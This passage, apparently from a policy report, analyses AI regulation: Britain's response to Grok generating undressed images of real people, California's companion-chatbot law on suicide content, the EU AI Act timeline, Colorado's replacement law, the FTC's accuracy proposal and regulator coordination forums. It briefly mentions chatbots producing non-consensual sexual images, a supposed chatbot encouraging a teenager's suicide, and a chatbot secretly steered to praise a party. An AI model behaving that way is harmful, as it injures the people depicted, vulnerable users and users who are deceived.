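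Parliament had approved the offence in June 2025, but the government had not brought it into force when Grok users began generating undressed images of people that December. It took effect about six weeks later, too late to cover the first wave of images.

The offence applies whether the person uses a chatbot or ordinary photo-editing software. The law is more about images than AI, so it should not need rewriting when the technology changes. But it is hard to enforce, because the police are unlikely to hear about a picture that its maker never shares. The company that runs the chatbot can do much more by refusing the request.

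Britain can close the gap in its online safety law without a separate law for chatbots. Ofcom had explained that the Online Safety Act leaves out some chatbots and covers others only for part of what they produce. In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Extending the Act would be simpler than writing a new one because Ofcom already has staff and the power to fine. Ofcom can enforce the change only once it takes effect.

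Data protection law already applied to xAI, so the gap in British law was narrower than it appeared in the debate about Grok. But Britain had no way to punish users and did not clearly require every chatbot company to prevent illegal images.

### California's companion chatbot law

Italy had only privacy rules to use against Replika, whereas California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets out what a chatbot company must do about conversations on suicide. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

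An operator must have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must take measures against sexually explicit images for these users as well. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

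Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Families therefore do not have to wait for a regulator, and lawyers have some reason to take cases where the financial loss is small. Illinois's biometric law uses fixed damages similarly, but it does not require proof of actual injury.

To sue under California's SB 243, a person must have suffered an injury that resulted from a violation of the law. Families therefore face much of the same difficulty in proving causation as they do in ordinary negligence cases. Suppose a company never published its suicide procedure, and a teenager who used its chatbot killed himself. The violation is obvious, but his parents would still have to show that it contributed to his death. They would have a better case if the company had no procedure at all and the transcript showed the chatbot encouraging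 him.

The extra protections for minors also depend on what the operator knows, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may never see a reminder. The statute may still have changed how companies design their chatbots, but lawsuits filed before 2026 had already pushed Character.AI and OpenAI to add safeguards. No court appears to have awarded damages under the statute so far.

Colorado passed its own chatbot law in 2026. *Summary of Legislation 2026* (Vivek, 2026), a guide by the state legislature's staff, lists duties on suicide prevention, sexually explicit content and the privacy of minors, and tools for parents. New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

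### Duties before sale in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, makers of some software must show that it meets safety requirements before selling it, as European law already requires of makers of lifts and toys. The Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses outright, sets conditions on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

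The high-risk list includes software that ranks job applicants, manages workers or scores borrowers. A company that wants to sell a hiring tool will have to identify its risks, check its training data for bias, measure its accuracy and write technical documentation. It must also design the tool to keep records and to let a person oversee it. It then declares that the tool complies and registers it in an EU database. For most uses on the list, the company assesses compliance itself, without an outside auditor.

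That is still much more than New York City's hiring law requires. The Act also covers things the GDPR does not, such as the quality of software that a company sells to employers without handling applicants' data itself.

Among other things, the EU's AI Act bans using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to exploit children's vulnerabilities and, except for medical or safety reasons, to read emotions at work or in schools. It also bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which seems to describe Clearview. But the Act mainly applies to companies that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there, and Clearview has left the European market. European authorities had also ruled against Clearview under the GDPR before the ban existed, so the ban adds little.

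In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules after companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. After the scandal over Grok, legislators used the same amendments to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; fines for breaking the prohibitions |
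| 2 August 2026 | European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 4% under the GDPR. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

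No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the Act works, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply and the Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months. The prohibitions are a fairer test because they have applied for 22 months, and for the past 16 months regulators have been able to fine companies that break them.

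Job applicants in Europe will have to wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's main protections. Until then they depend on the GDPR, and regulators have already enforced its rules on automated decisions against Foodinho.

### Colorado's law

Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes how Colorado's broad 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but businesses criticised it and attempts to amend it failed. In a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on a new version and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The case led to a pause in enforcement because the state was about to replace the law.

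On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

| | The 2024 law | The 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A separate duty to avoid it | Existing discrimination law applies |
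| Before using the software | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice to consumers | Notice to consumers |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation and a chance to correct data | Right to request and correct data, and to have a person review the decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It applies if software that processes personal data "materially" influences the decision, so employers can't avoid it as easily as they can avoid New York City's hiring law by having a manager make the final decision.

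Someone in Colorado who loses a job because of software will learn that the employer used it, and the employer will have 30 days to answer her request. If the software recorded two years of experience instead of 12, she can correct the mistake. This is better than getting no reply, but it will not help much if her data is correct and the software marks down everyone from a particular college, because the reviewer sees one case at a time. Colorado has dropped the 2024 law's impact assessments, which would have been more likely to catch that problem.

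The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a problem first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, so its results will depend heavily on the attorney general's office. In a letter with its draft rules of 6 October, the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

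This did not reassure businesses. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office and that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the law's effective date, or other relief such as a grace period. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints from technology and banking groups. EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

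Crenshaw reasonably objects that companies must design a review process without knowing the final rules. But another year's delay would push Coloradans' first protection back to 2028, four years after the state first legislated. The attorney general could enforce the parts that are already clear, such as the duty to tell people about the software, and allow more time for the rest.

### The FTC's argument against state laws

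Colorado also faces opposition from the FTC. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain within 90 days when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". According to Moriarty, the agency published its answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July, more than three months late. Both commissioners voted to seek comments on it.

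The argument starts from ordinary deception law. AI companies tell customers, directly or through their marketing, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. If a company secretly designs a system to pursue some other goal, it misleads customers who rely on that promise. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the FTC's examples, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive subjects without telling users.

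The FTC argues that a company that changes its outputs to obey a state law can still deceive its customers, so the state law is no defence. If the state law requires the deception, the FTC says the two laws conflict and federal law overrides the state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the agency has to argue that it does so by implication.

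A company that sold a chatbot as neutral but secretly instructed it to praise one political party would be deceiving people, and the FTC should be able to act. The agency accepts that an ordinary mistake by an AI system is not in itself deceptive.

The further claim that this overrides Colorado's law is much weaker, partly because the FTC's position is that a company can avoid deception by clearly telling users that its system has a different objective, as DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. A company could therefore comply with both laws by following the state law and telling its customers how this affects the product. The laws conflict only if the state requires the company to keep the change secret.

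Colorado's new law does not require that, and it does not dictate what answers companies' systems should give. The FTC objects to the law's liability provisions, saying they pressure developers to alter outputs. But those provisions apply the state's existing discrimination law to decisions made with software. If that pressure were enough to override a state law, much of ordinary discrimination law could be at risk whenever an employer used AI.

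The FTC also tends to treat reducing bias and improving accuracy as opposites. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, rejected this view in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The two goals can conflict, but they often coincide. If software learned from managers who overlooked good women, its low scores underrate women's ability to do the job, so removing the bias makes the software more accurate and gives the employer who buys it a better product.

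Groups that agree on little else objected on free speech grounds. Writing for a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, also focused its comments on the First Amendment's limits on AI regulation. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the plan with the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertisements for sugary food, after which Congress cut the agency's powers. It also criticised the FTC for not identifying a false advertisement or a deceived consumer. The same two commissioners had demanded better evidence than the FTC offered for this plan before they would keep the order against Rytr.

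TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, had objected to the procedure before the draft appeared. Its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (March 2026) quoted Ferguson's own view that agencies go too far when they use a supposedly nonbinding policy statement to announce "de facto rules". It also noted that the FTC had long encouraged state laws against deception because federal enforcers could not handle every problem.

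The statement was still a proposal on 19 August, according to DiResta, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not cancel Colorado's law, since only a court can decide that federal law overrides it. But it could discourage compliance, because a company that wants to avoid testing its hiring software for bias could cite the FTC's warning.

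### The case against special laws

Colorado's experience supports the view that special laws are more trouble than they are worth. The state spent two years arguing about a statute that never protected anybody, while Massachusetts used existing laws to make Earnest change how it scored borrowers. The EU has postponed its rules on hiring and credit software by 16 months. New York City's hiring law took effect, but the city hardly enforced it.

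A special law can also duplicate an existing one or be weaker. Colorado's new provision on discrimination mostly confirms that existing law applies. Texas narrowed its AI law so that a discrimination claim requires intent as well as a bad outcome, according to Arnold & Porter. Federal job discrimination law allows an applicant to win without proving intent. If legislators pass a weak AI law and then treat the problem as solved, people may end up worse off.

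Laws written in haste also risk being blocked in court. An appeals court has blocked Minnesota's law against software that digitally undresses people in images. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for Grok, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thought xAI's lawsuit against it was a good one. A narrower law might have survived, and in the meantime xAI can present itself as a defender of free speech.

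These are good reasons to write fewer and better special laws, but they do not show that general law is enough. Delay and politics also affect the enforcement of general law, as in Britain's unfinished case against Clearview and the FTC's reversal over Rytr.

Special laws work best when they give a particular person a clear right and give somebody a strong reason to enforce it. Illinois's biometric law did both, which helps explain why it achieved more against Clearview than European fines did. The Take It Down Act sets platforms a clear 48-hour deadline, but victims have to rely on the FTC to penalise a platform that misses it. Colorado's replacement law gives rejected applicants useful rights, but they depend on an attorney general who has promised to be patient in enforcing them.

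## Whether coordination forums closed the gaps

An AI product can fall under several regulators, and even together they may not cover all the harm it does. Many countries have therefore set up coordination forums, which are standing groups where regulators with different mandates, or from different countries, share information and align their work. These forums have helped regulators announce cases together and explain who is responsible for what. They have rarely led to an order or a fine, and they cannot give members powers that their statutes do not grant.

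### What a forum may do

A domestic forum brings together regulators that enforce overlapping laws in one country. For example, a company that adds AI to a website where patients discuss their health may have to follow data protection, online safety and consumer law. An international network brings together regulators that enforce similar laws in different countries, often against the same company.

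Regulators can publish research or guidance together without special powers. Sharing evidence is harder, because their statutes limit what confidential company information they may pass on. In a joint investigation, they gather evidence together but usually decide separately. The British and Australian privacy regulators investigated Clearview AI this way, and only the British one imposed a fine. A forum can bind its members only if legislators have given it that power.

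| Body | Members | Power over members |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (UK) | Competition, financial, privacy and communications regulators | None |
| Canadian Digital Regulators Forum | Competition, privacy and communications regulators, and the Copyright Board | None |
| Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG (Australia) | Competition, privacy, media and online safety regulators | None |
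| Platform of digital regulators (Netherlands) | Competition, financial, privacy and media regulators | None |
| Global Privacy Assembly | More than 130 privacy authorities | None |
| Consumer Protection Cooperation Network (EU) | National consumer authorities | They must generally help each other on request |
| European Data Protection Board (EDPB) | EU data protection authorities | It can settle their disputes with a binding decision |

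### The British forum

Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) launched the voluntary Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. The FCA, which supervises financial firms, became a full member the following April. According to the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), the forum had a core team of 16 people, and staff at the four regulators also worked on its projects.

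Much of the forum's work is research. It surveyed 4,000 consumers about generative AI and found that 70% wanted developers to do more to stop their tools from creating harmful content. It also studied the future of synthetic media. The Grok scandal soon showed that this subject mattered, but research could not extend Ofcom's powers over chatbots.

The DRCF estimated that its joint AI research had probably saved each regulator £200,000. That is plausible, since four regulators commissioning similar surveys separately would pay for the work four times. Companies can benefit from joint guidance too. In March 2025 the ICO and the CMA published a shared view that the laws they enforce allow developers to release large general-purpose models openly or keep them closed. Without it, a developer might have worried that the CMA would favour open release to promote competition while the ICO objected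 to it on privacy grounds.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) does not include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces Britain's discrimination law and therefore has the most direct interest in biased hiring software. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, so the DRCF includes fewer than a third of them.

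Early on, a House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step", according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The peers were concerned that it lacked robust systems for coordinating the regulators' objectives and resolving conflicts between them.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The DRCF's most ambitious project, the AI and Digital Hub, let a company put a question to several regulators through a single service. It ran as a government-funded pilot from April 2024 to March 2025. It was free and open to businesses of any size, as long as their idea was innovative, offered some public benefit and fell under at least two of the four regulators. One regulator led the work on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the text. The advice was informal and not binding.

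The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
| Partial help | 11 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time | 93 to 169 days |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

Even the fastest answer took about two-thirds longer than the target, and the slowest took three times the target. A start-up could change its product or run out of money in five and a half months.

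The Hub's pilot cost about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped. A permanent service should be cheaper, since a fifth of the money went on setting up the pilot. Other companies can learn from the eight anonymised case studies the forum published. But demand was low. The Hub received only 30 applications in a year, despite a marketing campaign that made 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn.

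The forum commissioned a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate the pilot. Companies told the evaluators that they understood the rules better and had saved time and money. One applicant said the advice had kept it from launching in Britain without knowing which requirements existed. The evaluators also found that some companies had expected faster answers and others did not know enough about the law to ask a useful question. They recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and adding other services.

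The DRCF chose the evaluators and wrote the public summary of their findings, so the summary's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. The DRCF also conceded that "fully cohesive responses" were still an ambition. This is a serious shortcoming, because companies could already get separate answers by writing to each regulator.

The DRCF says it has since launched a successor to its earlier hub, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time and began with AI agents. Both hubs help companies that want to obey the law, so a company about to launch a risky product without proper safeguards has little reason to apply.

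### Canada, Australia and the Netherlands

Canada's Competition Bureau, privacy commissioner and communications regulator set up a forum in 2023, and the Copyright Board joined later. It lets them share knowledge and study subjects such as AI together. The privacy commissioner investigated Grok under his own statute. He lacked the power to make xAI suspend its image tool, and the forum could not give it to him.

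Cooperation between Canada's federal and provincial privacy commissioners has achieved more. Their joint investigation of Clearview led to binding orders because the provincial commissioners, unlike the federal one, could issue them.

Four Australian regulators formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) in March 2022. It is not a decision-making body and does not affect its members' powers. It has published papers on the risks of algorithms and on large language models, but its members have handled their main AI cases separately. The privacy commissioner ruled on facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart, and the competition and consumer authority sued Microsoft over Copilot.

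The Dutch regulators created their platform in October 2021. Dutch authorities have also made good use of cooperation before a law takes effect. In November 2024, after working with many other regulators, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government on how to divide enforcement of the EU AI Act. Settling such questions in advance is much easier than settling them during a case, as Italy's lost fine against OpenAI shows.

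Independent assessments of these three forums are scarce, and the number of papers a forum publishes or meetings it holds is not evidence that it has protected anyone.

### Two British investigations on one day

On 3 February 2026 the ICO opened investigations into X and xAI over Grok, and Ofcom published an update on its own investigation into X. *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo, 2026) described the two regulators' investigations as parallel but different in scope. The ICO said that it and Ofcom share expertise and align their approaches through the DRCF.

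The timing helped the public, who could learn on a single day that Ofcom was examining how X dealt with illegal images on its platform and that the ICO was examining how both companies had used people's data. Ofcom also explained which chatbots it could not regulate, so victims and members of parliament knew where the gap was.

The coordination did not make the cases fast. Ofcom opened its investigation 22 days before the ICO did, but according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), it had not reached even a provisional finding by mid-October. Canada's privacy commissioner, working on his own, had published his findings in June.

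The two regulators also could not combine their powers. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make payment providers, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service, but only for breaches of the Online Safety Act. It cannot do this on the ICO's behalf if xAI has misused somebody's photograph. The ICO can investigate the standalone Grok app under data protection law, but it does not need the DRCF to do so.

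In its plan for 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) promised research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks. The review could be valuable if it identifies harms that none of the four regulators can act against, because Parliament could then decide whether to fill the gaps.

### The ChatGPT taskforce

European data protection authorities set up a taskforce on ChatGPT through the EDPB in April 2023. The taskforce published its first report on 23 May 2024, more than a year after Italy's Garante got OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

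William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* called the ChatGPT taskforce's report the board's first official document on how the GDPR and AI fit together. The report set out common views on questions such as whether developers may scrape the web for training data. On accuracy, the taskforce said that a developer cannot excuse a breach by arguing that compliance is technically impossible. It also said that OpenAI could not make users responsible for its own data protection duties through a clause in its terms.

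These views were preliminary and, as PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) noted, did not prejudge what each authority would conclude in its own investigation. The members did not contradict each other, but mainly because only the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

The taskforce may still have spared OpenAI and the authorities some of the kind of duplication seen in the Clearview cases, because its members drew up a shared list of questions for the company. In February 2025 the EDPB extended the taskforce's remit from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general.

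Deadlines may help more than another taskforce, because an authority that must finish by a set date cannot wait indefinitely for others to act first. A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure, which the EDPB has welcomed, will set time limits for cross-border investigations from April 2027.

### Joint statements

In August 2023, 12 members of the Global Privacy Assembly published a joint statement telling social media companies to protect users' public information from scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. After discussions with some of the companies, 16 authorities issued a second statement in October 2024, which added that the companies must obey privacy law when they use personal data to train AI.

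Addressing the platforms was sensible because they have offices and customers in many of these countries, whereas Clearview can ignore a foreign fine. But the statements created no new duties, and the authorities could not penalise a company for disregarding them. Each authority still had to open a case under its own law.

Sixty-one data protection authorities backed a joint statement on AI-generated images on 23 February 2026, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI*. xAI had introduced its main restrictions on Grok more than five weeks earlier. A joint statement may help a small country's data protection authority that a large company might otherwise ignore, but this one came too late to stop the first wave of images.

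In the United States, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly promised in April 2023 to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. More federal departments joined a year later.

Within months of the next change of president, the employment commission and the consumer finance bureau had withdrawn guidance on automated decisions, and the FTC has since proposed treating some efforts to reduce bias as deception. The underlying discrimination statutes have lasted much better than the joint statement, which each agency could abandon without asking the others because it set out priorities and was not a legal commitment.

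### When cooperation got results

The EU's consumer network has a stronger legal basis than a voluntary forum. If an authority in one member state asks for help stopping a breach, its counterpart in another must generally investigate and act. When a company breaks the law in many countries, the authorities can run a coordinated action with the European Commission and negotiate a single set of commitments.

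The EU's network of national consumer authorities negotiated with Tinder, a dating app that offered people personalised discounts without telling them the discounts were personalised. Dutch and Swedish authorities led the case, and in March 2024 Tinder agreed to tell users across the EU that it calculated the discounts automatically. Tinder paid no fine and could continue to personalise its prices. The network does not appear to have taken coordinated action against a chatbot company, even though BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called in 2023 for urgent investigations of generative AI.

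Joint investigations can also be fairly quick. In June 2024, the ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner began examining a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, and they published their findings a year later. The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian commissioner, who had the same evidence, had no power to fine. The case was not about AI, but sharing evidence in an AI case would not give the commissioner that power either.

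In Britain, the CMA and the ICO worked together on Google's plan to replace the cookies that track people across websites. The CMA worried that the plan would favour Google's own advertising business, while the ICO wanted less tracking. In 2022 Google gave the CMA binding commitments, and the two regulators monitored them together. Google later abandoned the plan, so the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. The cooperation lasted years and dealt with a conflict between privacy and competition, but the commitments were binding because of the CMA's competition powers.

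### A single AI regulator

Some British politicians think better cooperation will never be enough. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Its chair, Alex Sobel, argued for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on companies that develop AI as well as those that use it (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The government had two months to reply and does not appear to have agreed to create the regulator.

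Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for AI legislation for several years, argued in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that several regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". New York City's experience supports him, since the department enforcing its hiring law lacked that expertise and missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. A single regulator could hire specialists once, instead of having 13 regulators compete for them, and would give people one place to complain.

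On 4 February 2026, the day after the Grok announcements, the equality commission, the ICO and Ofcom gave evidence to the human rights committee. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators warned that statutory powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation. Public bodies have an interest in asking for bigger budgets and keeping their responsibilities, but the New York department had also received no extra resources for its new task.

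An older argument against a new regulator is that AI causes different problems in different industries. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, concluded that Britain did not need one and that "all regulators must adapt" (reported in ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*). Much of the argument still holds after ChatGPT. If a bank uses biased software to reject borrowers, the case involves lending, personal data and discrimination. An AI regulator would be a fourth authority involved, so the government would still need a forum to coordinate them.

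A single regulator would not necessarily have closed the gap over Grok either, because under the same Online Safety Act it would have had no more power over private images than Ofcom did.

The argument for a new body is stronger where no existing regulator has the necessary powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified several such gaps in the oversight of the most capable models, including no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. Coordination through the DRCF cannot fill these gaps because none of its members has the powers needed. Parliament could create a specialist regulator for advanced AI development and leave misleading advertisements and unlawful data use to the CMA and the ICO.

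A legal duty to cooperate would be a smaller change, and the Lords committee that criticised the DRCF recommended one. It would probably have made little difference to the Grok investigations, since Ofcom and the ICO were already working together. It would help more when one regulator delays the others or two disagree. In the Hub, any regulator involved could hold up an answer by not approving it. A duty to respond within eight weeks would have put pressure on the slowest one.
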